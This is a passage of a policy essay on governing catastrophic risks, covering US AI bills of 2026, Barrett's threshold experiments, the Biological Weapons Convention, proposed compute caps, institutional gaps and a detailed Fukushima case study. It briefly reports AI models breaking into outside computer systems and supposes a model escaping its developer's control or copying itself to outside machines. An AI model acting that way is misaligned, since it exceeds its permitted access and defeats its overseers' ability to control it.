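The US Congress has been slower. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its original version would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its requirements would have varied with the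 developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The summer's incidents, in which AI models broke into outside computer systems, changed the mood. By mid-September two senators from opposing parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Yet none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. President Trump still opposed regulation.

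*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a big change since June.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

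The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe. Evaluators who work inside a company can see its test results, and a limit on capabilities resembles a hard quota that the government can adjust as it learns. The MONITOR Act's approval system would give the government a clear point at which to block a model, but it depends on good information about the model. Approval before release would also do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research. The FRONTIER Act would be the easiest to revise as knowledge improves, though a regulator with no binding standard may find it hard to justify blocking a model that its developer insists is safe.

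The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its SI Force has told frontier AI developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach to model releases into law. So the summer's incidents, which fell far short of a catastrophe, were enough to bring some action. But a president's policy is easier to drop than a law, and the next president may drop this one.

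Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until the middle of 2028, because they take effect 18 months after the bill becomes law. Amodei feared that a far more dangerous swarm of AI agents might appear in 2027.

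## Why can one government not control a risk that crosses borders?

An American law can stop an American company from training a dangerous AI model, but a developer in another country can carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, so they have some reason to stress how little a national one would achieve. But few people dispute that one government cannot control such a risk alone, and the same is true of viruses and the climate.

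One government could manage some of these risks alone, though. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth, one rich country could deflect it and save everyone else at no cost to them.

### Everyone, the weakest, or just one

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how many countries have to help supply them. Anomaly's (2009) *Book Review* of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* describes a spectrum from goods that need every country to goods that need only one.

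Slowing climate change takes "aggregate effort" because the danger depends on the world's total emissions. The United States and China were the two largest emitters at the time of the 2007 climate talks in Bali, yet neither produced more than a quarter of the total, according to Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. A country that cuts its emissions alone gets little of the benefit, and its factories may move abroad. Countries that join a treaty are still tempted to leave the work to others. Canada had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time, but its emissions were more than 30 percent above its limit and the treaty gave it no reason to comply.

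Eradicating a disease depends on the "weakest link", the country least able to contain it. Smallpox killed over a million people a year when the worldwide vaccination campaign began. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby, the disease would still exist. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and according to Resources, the campaign probably could not succeed today.

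Keeping dangerous pathogens inside laboratories has the same structure. Suppose each of 190 countries has a 99 percent chance of preventing a disastrous leak over some period, independently of the others. The chance that they all succeed is 0.99^190, or about 14.8 percent. If one government makes its own laboratories perfectly safe, that chance rises only to about 15.0 percent.

A government has little reason to free-ride on a weakest-link good, because if it fails to do its part, it loses the benefit too. The usual obstacle is that some countries can't do their part, so richer countries have a selfish reason to pay for clinics or laboratory equipment there. Such funding won't help if a country is running a secret weapons programme.

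A government can act alone in the exceptional cases where a "single best effort" is enough, such as deflecting an asteroid, designing a satellite navigation system or inventing a vaccine.

### When one country will pay for everybody

Barrett describes an exception in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). When a project either succeeds or fails as a whole, the country that gains most has reason to pay for all of it if its own benefit exceeds the total cost.

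Suppose a vaccine against a family of viruses would cost $10 billion to develop and would spare the world $100 billion of expected harm, a quarter of it in the United States. The American benefit is $25 billion, so the US government should pay even if nobody else does. If the vaccine would spare the world only $30 billion, the American benefit drops to $7.5 billion. No country would then pay alone, although the world would get back three times the cost.

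Barrett was fairly hopeful about all-or-nothing projects, because countries can see that these will fail unless they share the bill. European governments shared the cost of founding CERN, the particle physics laboratory, under a 1953 treaty. Barrett was less hopeful when the people who would benefit are poor. Americans caught polio, so the people who stood to benefit from a vaccine were not all poor. But in 2000 only 10 percent of the world's health research money went to the diseases that made up 90 percent of the burden on the poorest people.

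Even when several countries could each afford to supply a public good alone, they may supply too little of it because, as Anomaly pointed out, each government would rather another one paid.

One country can reduce some technological risks for everyone by inventing a remedy that others can use, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, a faster way of detecting outbreaks, or a published method for making AI models behave as intended. But it can't on its own prevent people elsewhere from making the virus or training a dangerous model. One country could also cool the planet with sulphate particles by itself, but other countries may not want it to.

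### Groups of ten and a shared disaster

Countries might still cooperate if they all feared the same disaster enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to keep or to spend on poker chips for the group. A student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each of the group's ten members 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, which ensured that nobody lost their own money. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

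Each student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine had bought theirs, a student who bought none would save €6 but lose €15, so it made sense to contribute. Eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster. In each of the two that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. In another version, the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded.

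Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg told some groups that it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and that a computerised wheel would pick the number afterwards. On average these groups bought 77 chips, about half as many as when the threshold was known. The students had pledged about 16 chips each but bought fewer than eight. Nine of the ten groups had no chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance.

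The reason is that, once the group is within the uncertain range, a student who pays €1 for another chip gets a benefit of only 20 cents, although the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. The chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student, and it earns the student another 5 cents.

If the range were narrower, each chip would remove more of the risk. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated that buying chips would stop making sense for an individual once the range was wider than about 16 chips. They compared five levels of uncertainty, with ten groups at each.

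| Threshold for disaster | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of escape when the range was 145 to 155, but every group failed when it was 140 to 160.

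These groups were students playing for a few euros, not governments, and they had only one chance to decide. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120, while others knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. With a target of $120, 90 percent of the informed groups would have succeeded, but only 30 percent of the uninformed ones. Other groups started out uninformed and learned halfway through that the target was between $108 and $132. Of these, 70 percent would have met a $120 target, though with ten groups per condition the improvement could have been due to chance. Only 20 percent raised the $132 needed to be certain of meeting the target.

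Real negotiators usually know even less than the players did, since nobody tells them that every value in a range is equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports another experiment, in which cooperation suffered most when the players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Negotiators face similar uncertainty with AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

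A treaty can set a clear limit even where there is no clear natural threshold, but exceeding the agreed limit does no harm by itself, so governments have to attach a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which made staying out of the treaty more expensive than joining.

### Rules without inspectors

Penalties are hard to arrange because no authority stands above governments. A state can tax its citizens and jail those who refuse to pay, but the United Nations cannot tax anyone, and countries choose which treaties to join.

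Governments can threaten to stop cooperating if others do, and Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods explains why such threats work better in small groups. If two countries share a lake, each can threaten to resume polluting if the other does. The threat is believable because cleaning up alone isn't worth the cost. If a hundred countries share the atmosphere and one drops out, the other ninety-nine would mostly hurt themselves by polluting again. When the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, other countries went ahead anyway.

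Treaties may also leave out the most important obligation. China hid the early outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, and the virus then spread around the world. International health rules then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had broken no legal obligation. Governments later revised the rules, but Barrett thought the new ones still did too little to provide the capacity to detect outbreaks.

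The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. Nearly 190 countries belong to it, but it has no inspectors to check that they comply. It has a support office of about four people in Geneva, while the treaty on chemical weapons has its own inspectorate, with a staff of about 500. The Soviet Union helped to launch the biological treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, including the laboratory that leaked anthrax in 1979.

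A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, which the United States denied. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Even if the accusation had been true and most of the council had believed it, the United States could have vetoed the investigation.

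Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The concern about missing cheats has some force, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small laboratory can clean up before inspectors arrive. But inspections can deter a large programme like the Soviet one even if they miss a small one.

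In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on its agenda, and asked it to finish before the next review conference, which is due by 2027. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In December 2024 it failed to agree on a package that included a mechanism for reviewing new science. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. Software might detect suspicious purchases or publications, but it can't show what happens inside a laboratory that a government refuses to open.

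Biological weapons have a treaty, but Wilson argues in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* that bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI do not fit neatly into existing treaties, which leaves each country "more or less free" to develop them without safeguards. Wilson wants a binding treaty with a body of experts, rules for securing laboratories and oversight of scientific publications. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp describe the current arrangements as fragmented and insufficient, and say that even where dedicated rules exist, their effectiveness is often doubtful.

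### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

When American AI companies began calling for slower development in September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reported that Trump refused to slow down because China would catch up. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Beijing also compared the appeals to a Cold War playbook.

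China had reason to object to the wording as well as the idea. In the essay that set off much of the discussion, Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. The Chinese government may therefore suspect that "pacing" means keeping China behind. Its criticism doesn't prove that it would refuse a limit that bound both sides equally.

The United States and China have started talking about AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account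 that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that month that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

An incident channel could be useful quickly. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, the channel might prevent a repeat of the secrecy over SARS. "Human control" is much harder to turn into a rule. Two governments can agree to the phrase but disagree about whether a general who approves a hundred targets an hour is in control, and neither has offered to let the other check. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also made generous pledges when the threshold for danger was unclear.

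On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a wider agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Including independent checks is a promising start, because the biological weapons treaty lacks them. The G20 is also a sensible place to begin, since it includes both the United States and China and is much smaller than the United Nations. But the compact is still a proposal. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI law, so Britain will probably be asking other countries to accept duties that it has not yet written into its own law.

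### Would a stronger world authority be worse than the danger?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some inventions might require far more than an agreement between governments. He imagined that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials. If one person in ten million wanted to use it, there would be about 800 such people worldwide, and any of them could destroy a city.

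Punishing people after they had used the bomb would be useless, so governments in every country would have to catch them beforehand. Bostrom described an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in when it detects any. People could build the bomb in any country that refused to take part, so the system would also need worldwide enforcement. Bostrom acknowledged that such a system could be abused and did not claim that any existing technology justifies it. He argued that we don't know what people will invent next and could not currently respond in time to an invention like this bomb.

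In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warned that a world government might become totalitarian and last for a very long time. Past totalitarian governments fell to foreign armies, or softened when a leader died and the successors could see that people elsewhere lived better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies or richer neighbours, and better surveillance would help it find dissenters. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of such a government arising within a thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. His guess was 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall, and 25 percent if only one country remained.

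On Caplan's figures, a single world government would add about 25 percentage points of risk over a thousand years, roughly the same as a separate danger with a yearly chance of 0.03 percent. The Oxford brief of 2014 assumed a yearly chance of 0.1 percent for technological catastrophes, so on probability alone, a world government that prevented most of them might be worthwhile. But the catastrophe in the brief would destroy only a tenth of civilisation's value, whereas Caplan's would ruin most people's lives for a thousand years. Nobody can derive either probability from evidence, but the comparison shows that anyone who proposes a world government has to count the danger it would create, which could easily be as large as the one it removes.

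In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018) objects that people move too quickly from calling a threat global to calling for global governance. Asteroids, diseases, wars and AI differ so much that one kind of institution is unlikely to suit them all. Lerner sees advantages in separate and even competing national efforts, including redundancy, less groupthink and leaders whom voters can hold to account.

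Barrett's categories support Lerner's case for redundancy against some threats but not others. If three countries each have a 70 percent chance of deflecting an asteroid, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 percent. But each additional country that keeps a dangerous pathogen adds another chance of a leak. If threats differ this much, no single answer can be right for all of them, so Lerner goes too far in concluding that nation-states are best able to respond to any existential threat.

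Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and longstanding critic of precautionary regulation, doubts that global controls on AI could work at all. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that many nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were developing them. He also warns that sweeping controls could restrict liberty or make nations more hostile to each other. He prefers constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies, along with informal norms. These are inexpensive and can start at once, but they do little to stop a government that has decided to cheat.

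Scher and colleagues propose controls that fall between Thierer's norms and Bostrom's tags. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk", and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that limit. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect ordinary people. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

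Advanced AI needs thousands of expensive chips from a small number of manufacturers, and the plan depends on inspectors being able to count those chips. Inspectors could not track biology equipment in the same way, because it is cheap and almost every hospital and university has some. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the current course creates more. They also admit that the political will for the agreement did not exist in late 2025.

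Counting chips would not be enough for long either, because better algorithms can make up for less computing power. The coalition would therefore also restrict some research and use interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. As algorithms improved, inspectors would increasingly have to watch researchers instead of machines.

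## What is missing between companies, experts and governments?

Companies can make a dangerous product safer, experts can work out how it might fail, and governments can forbid it. Together, they might catch dangers that any one of them would miss. If each group independently had a 90 percent chance of stopping a given danger, all three would fail in only one of 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

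Usually, though, no group can stop a danger by itself. A company has to report a worrying test result, experts have to interpret it correctly, and a government has to act on their advice. If each step goes right 90 percent of the time, all three go right only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so more than a quarter of the dangers get through even though the groups are as competent as before.

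### Five gaps

An institutional gap exists when controlling a risk requires a task that no single institution has the knowledge, motive and authority to perform. A weakness in one group creates a gap only if no other group can make up for it. For example, a factory that neglects safety may do little harm if an inspector understands the process and can close the plant.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Weakness left uncorrected |
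|---|---|---|
| Information | Those who know need not tell | Governments know less than the people they regulate |
| Incentive | Those who could act do not bear the loss | Companies buy too little protection |
| Authority | Those who worry cannot decide | Experts can warn but cannot give orders |
| Responsibility | Everyone can point to someone else | All three: companies cite the rules, governments cite the experts, and experts say they only advise |
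| Continuity | Nobody is charged with the long term | Governments look to the next election, and company managers to the next few years |

Information asymmetry and experts' reluctance to warn both widen the information gap, and the judgement-proof problem widens the incentive gap. One gap can also worsen another. An official who has not seen a company's test results has little basis for ordering it to stop, and a company that expects no such order has less reason to spend money on safety.

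### Organised irresponsibility

Beck called the responsibility gap "organised irresponsibility", a phrase from the subtitle of his 1988 book *Gegengifte* ("antidotes"). He meant that institutions can all follow their rules and still produce a danger for which those rules hold nobody accountable. Suppose a dozen factories each discharge a legal amount of waste into a river, and the fish die. Each factory can show its permit. The ministry can show that it followed scientific advice in setting every limit, and the scientists can show that the ministry asked them about one factory at a time.

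In the 2006 lecture, Beck argued that because modern risks come from human decisions, people always want to know who is to blame, yet the prevailing rules allow for accountability "only in extremely exceptional cases". One reason he gave is that long, complicated chains of cause and effect make it impossible to assign blame reliably, as in a financial crisis. Another is that harm can be delayed, as with nuclear waste, which may cause harm long after the people who produced it have died.

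In 2009 the International Risk Governance Council, an independent body based in Geneva, published *Risk Governance Deficits*, which lists 23 common failings, ten in assessing risks and thirteen in managing them. Several closely match the table, including missed early warnings, misrepresented information, failure to deal with externalities and shared resources, dispersed responsibilities, and an inability to reconcile long-term risks with pressure for quick results.

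The authority gap has no close counterpart on IRGC's list. The nearest item is a failure to respond to early warnings, which assumes that whoever receives the warning can act. The gap is probably missing because IRGC wrote the list for managers in government and industry to check their own organisations, and these managers usually have some power to decide. The list also covers mistakes that closing all five gaps in the table would not prevent, such as trusting a formal model too much, overlooking a remedy's side effects, and overreacting to a false alarm.

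IRGC's main example is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", which appeared in British cattle in 1986. Expert groups thought harm to humans unlikely but could not rule it out, and the authorities repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe. The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both animal health and the interests of farming, and it communicated slowly, or not at all, with the Department of Health. Concern for the industry delayed a ban on feeding animal remains to cattle by five weeks. The epidemic had cost the government an estimated £4.4 billion by 2001, and the human form of the disease had killed 165 people by September 2009. Much of this failure took place inside a single government, so gaps can exist between two ministries as well as between a ministry and a company.

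### Fukushima: the forecast of 2002

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water knocked out the backup power, the cooling systems failed, and three reactor cores melted. About 150,000 people left their homes.

Japan's cabinet appointed an Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. Parliament set up a separate commission, NAIIC, which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). NAIIC thought the earthquake itself might have damaged vital equipment, but the cabinet's committee could not confirm this. Both inquiries agreed that the plant was unprepared for a large tsunami.

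TEPCO had designed the plant in the 1960s for a wave of 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The seawater cooling pumps stood on ground 4 metres above sea level, and the reactor buildings stood at 10 metres. So the engineers could tell that if a wave rose above 10 metres, the plant would lose its emergency generators and batteries as well as its cooling pumps.

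In February 2002 a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating the largest likely tsunami at a nuclear plant. TEPCO used it to estimate a height of 5.7 metres and raised the pumps. The method counted only tsunamis with reliable records, which go back 300 or 400 years. If a large tsunami comes once in 1,000 years on average, a 400-year record has about a two in three chance of containing none. Power companies had done some of the research behind the method, and NAIIC considered their involvement improper.

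Five months later a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a forecast of a larger danger. According to the Investigation Committee's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, the Headquarters forecast that a magnitude 8 earthquake of the kind that causes big tsunamis could happen anywhere along a deep-sea trench off Japan's east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had ever recorded one. The forecast included a probability but not the fault model engineers need to calculate the height of a wave.

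Seismologists were divided over the forecast. Kunihiko Shimazaki, who supported it, argued that the historical record was too short to rule out such an earthquake off Fukushima. Others thought earthquakes repeat past patterns, so one that had never happened there would not happen in the future. Hardly anyone expected magnitude 9 anywhere along the trench. TEPCO put the forecast earthquake at about magnitude 8.2, and the one that struck in 2011 released roughly 16 times as much energy. By 2002, some seismologists had warned of the right kind of danger in the right place but had underestimated its size.

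### How the warning got lost

Japan's Central Disaster Management Council convened a panel that met 17 times between 2003 and 2006 to decide which earthquakes the country should prepare for. Many members wanted to include areas with no record of large earthquakes, but the final report left out the earthquake forecast off Fukushima. The council's secretariat later told the Investigation Committee that listing an earthquake creates a legal duty to plan for it, so the grounds for listing one had to be persuasive.

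The council also paid no particular attention to regions with nuclear plants, according to the Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). Preparing for nuclear emergencies was the job of another body, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plants. But NISA set no tsunami standards of its own and relied on the civil engineers' method. This was a responsibility gap, since each body could assume another was dealing with the danger.

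The panel postponed a decision on poorly understood earthquakes until researchers had learned more from the sand and mud left by ancient tsunamis. The Investigation Committee found that officials tended to label very rare events with terms such as "residual risk" and then never return to them. It recommended a permanent arrangement for examining such events, which implies that Japan lacked one.

In 2008 TEPCO calculated what the forecast might mean for its plant. Its staff applied a model of an earthquake further north to the sea off Fukushima and got a wave more than 15 metres high. A second calculation, using a new scientific paper on the Jogan tsunami of 869, gave more than 9 metres. The higher figure was well above the 10 metres at which the plant would lose all power, and the lower one was more than twice the height of the ground where the pumps stood.

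TEPCO set both results aside. It regarded the 15-metre estimate as hypothetical because the model came from a different stretch of sea, and it considered the research on the Jogan tsunami unfinished. It asked the civil engineers' society to revise its models, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, and built no new defences while it waited. Asking for more research was reasonable, but the plant was still exposed to tsunamis in the meantime, and even an inconclusive estimate could have justified cheap precautions, such as moving some batteries uphill.

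TEPCO also estimated that a tsunami higher than the plant was designed for would come about once in 10,000 years, and concluded from this that the risk was not high. The provisional official estimate of the risk of reactor core damage, from all the causes considered, was one in a million per year, but those causes did not include tsunamis. If even one in ten tsunamis of that height had damaged a core, the risk from tsunamis alone would have been ten times the official estimate.

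The incentive gap helps to explain this complacency. NAIIC found that TEPCO considered whether tsunamis might force it to shut down reactors or weaken its position in lawsuits, but ignored the danger to the public. The company would have had to pay for a sea wall immediately, but could not have come close to covering the harm to the public without government help.

### Why the regulator did not insist

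NAIIC established that from 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the buildings could cut off all power. According to the summary of the Investigation Committee's interim report, NISA received results from TEPCO's calculations in August and September 2009, and again in March 2011, days before the disaster. NISA did not ask for any protective work on either occasion.

One reason was that since 1992 Japan had treated preparation for severe accidents as voluntary. Operators decided what to prepare for, and they considered mechanical failures and human error but not earthquakes or tsunamis. "We never thought of the occurrence of natural disasters" beyond the plant's design, one TEPCO official told the Investigation Committee. Another said that once they began to assume such disasters, "there'd be no end to it".

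NISA was also short of expertise. After a 2007 earthquake damaged another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, NISA focused much of its attention there. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, spent five years revising the earthquake guidelines. Its subcommittee included several seismologists but no tsunami specialist, and the commission had assumed that seismologists could handle tsunamis too.

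The government's past arguments in court made it harder to tighten the rules. When opponents of nuclear power sued, the government had argued that its existing rules made the plants safe enough, so a new requirement would have suggested that those rules had been inadequate all along. The same incentive gap therefore existed inside the government. NISA's officials, who worked within the ministry that promoted nuclear power, would have faced the embarrassment and the industry's objections immediately, while the benefit of a stricter rule would probably never have become visible.

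NAIIC called the relationship between NISA and the operators collusion and "regulatory capture". It found that NISA had told the operators they did not need to consider a long loss of power, and had then asked them to write the justification. TEPCO was supposed to finish checking its plants against the new earthquake guidelines by June 2009, but moved its own deadline to January 2016.

The lack of authority is clearest among the scientists. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, demanded to know why a panel on nuclear regulation had not mentioned the Jogan tsunami and called the omission unacceptable, but he had no authority to give TEPCO orders.

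The information gap was mostly between these insiders and everyone else. NISA published nothing about its discussions of tsunami defences and kept no records of them, so outside scientists, journalists and local people could not object. NISA also failed to tell the industry about measures that American regulators had secretly ordered at American nuclear plants to prepare for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed those measures on and TEPCO had adopted them.

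On 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami, TEPCO asked the education ministry to change the draft of a revised earthquake forecast because it read as if earthquakes like Jogan had happened often. The ministry agreed to consider clearer wording, but the disaster came first. The version released that November gave an average interval of about 600 years between such earthquakes. At that rate, the chance of one during the 40 years a reactor might run is roughly 6 percent.

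### Was it just negligence?

A simpler explanation is that TEPCO's managers carelessly ignored a clear warning. NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote of "willful negligence" and a "profoundly manmade disaster". The 2008 calculations and the lack of basic equipment support him. The plant had no stock of the batteries, air compressors or power-supply vehicles that staff needed once the electricity failed.

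The strongest evidence for this view is the Onagawa nuclear plant further up the coast, which belongs to another company. It faced a tsunami of about the same height and survived almost undamaged, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. Both companies had the same regulator and laws, so a more cautious company could avoid an accident despite the gaps.

But negligence does not explain why nobody corrected TEPCO. Between 2002 and 2011 the disaster council, the civil engineers, the Nuclear Safety Commission and NISA all had a chance to make the plant safer. NAIIC itself traced the accident to organisations and rules more than to any individual's incompetence, and warned that replacing people would not prevent another one. (Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits of obedience and conformity, which is less convincing, since British officials made some similar mistakes over BSE.)

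Japanese courts have found it hard to hold individuals responsible for the Fukushima disaster. A Tokyo court acquitted three former Tepco executives of criminal negligence in 2019, and a higher court upheld the verdict, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*. In 2022, judges in a shareholder lawsuit ordered four former executives to pay 13.3 trillion yen, or more than $90 billion, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025. It did not consider the long-term forecasts "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reported. The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

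The government has fared better still. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not responsible to the victims in four class actions, according to *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. Xinhua reports that a court in Osaka followed that precedent on 2 September 2026 in a case brought by 221 evacuees. The court ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about 90 million yen, out of the 2.9 billion the group had sought, but held that the state owed nothing because regulating TEPCO would hardly have prevented the accident.

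The judges' doubt about prevention is reasonable for a sea wall built for the forecast earthquake, because the real one was much bigger. It is less reasonable for watertight rooms, spare batteries and a practised plan for losing power, which would have helped against a wave of almost any size.

Parliament's commission concluded that people should have foreseen the disaster, while the High Court concluded that TEPCO's executives could not have done so. The court had to judge four people by the standards of their time, which other institutions had kept low. The forecast looked less pressing because the disaster council had left it out and NISA had not acted on it. Beck's phrase describes this outcome, but his explanation does not fit, because investigators traced the causes in detail within 16 months. The difficulty was that so many people had each made a defensible decision.

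Negligence explains well why TEPCO didn't act on its own calculations in 2008, but the gaps better explain why that failure went uncorrected until 2011. Japan has since replaced NISA with a more independent regulator, which addresses part of the problem. But in 2026 the president and chairperson of another utility, Chubu Electric, resigned over the company's manipulation of earthquake safety data for two reactors (*Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, Japan Today, 2026). The manipulation had gone on for years, so a more independent regulator alone does not close the information gap.

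### AI companies' plans for when prevention fails

At about 17:12 on the day of the tsunami, Fukushima's site superintendent told staff to consider using fire engines to pump water into the reactors. No plan had assigned that job to anyone, so no team thought the instruction was meant for them. About 11 hours passed before any water went in.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies could face the same kind of confusion. Their safety frameworks are mostly designed to prevent harm. They contain much less about what a company, its rivals, data centre owners and the government should do together if a dangerous model causes harm anyway.

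The frameworks also treat each hazard separately, and Mengesha describes several situations they don't cover. A cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems. Criminals might use AI agents on a large scale. A model might copy itself to outside computers but fail to make itself more capable, so nobody could tell how dangerous it was. In the last case, the developer would understand the model, a cloud company would control the machines, and only a government could compel others to help. These three might be discussing the problem with each other for the first time.

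Mengesha attributes the omission partly to incentives, since preparing for emergencies is another public good. Precise commitments also limit managers' freedom, and vagueness can help them negotiate with regulators and competitors.

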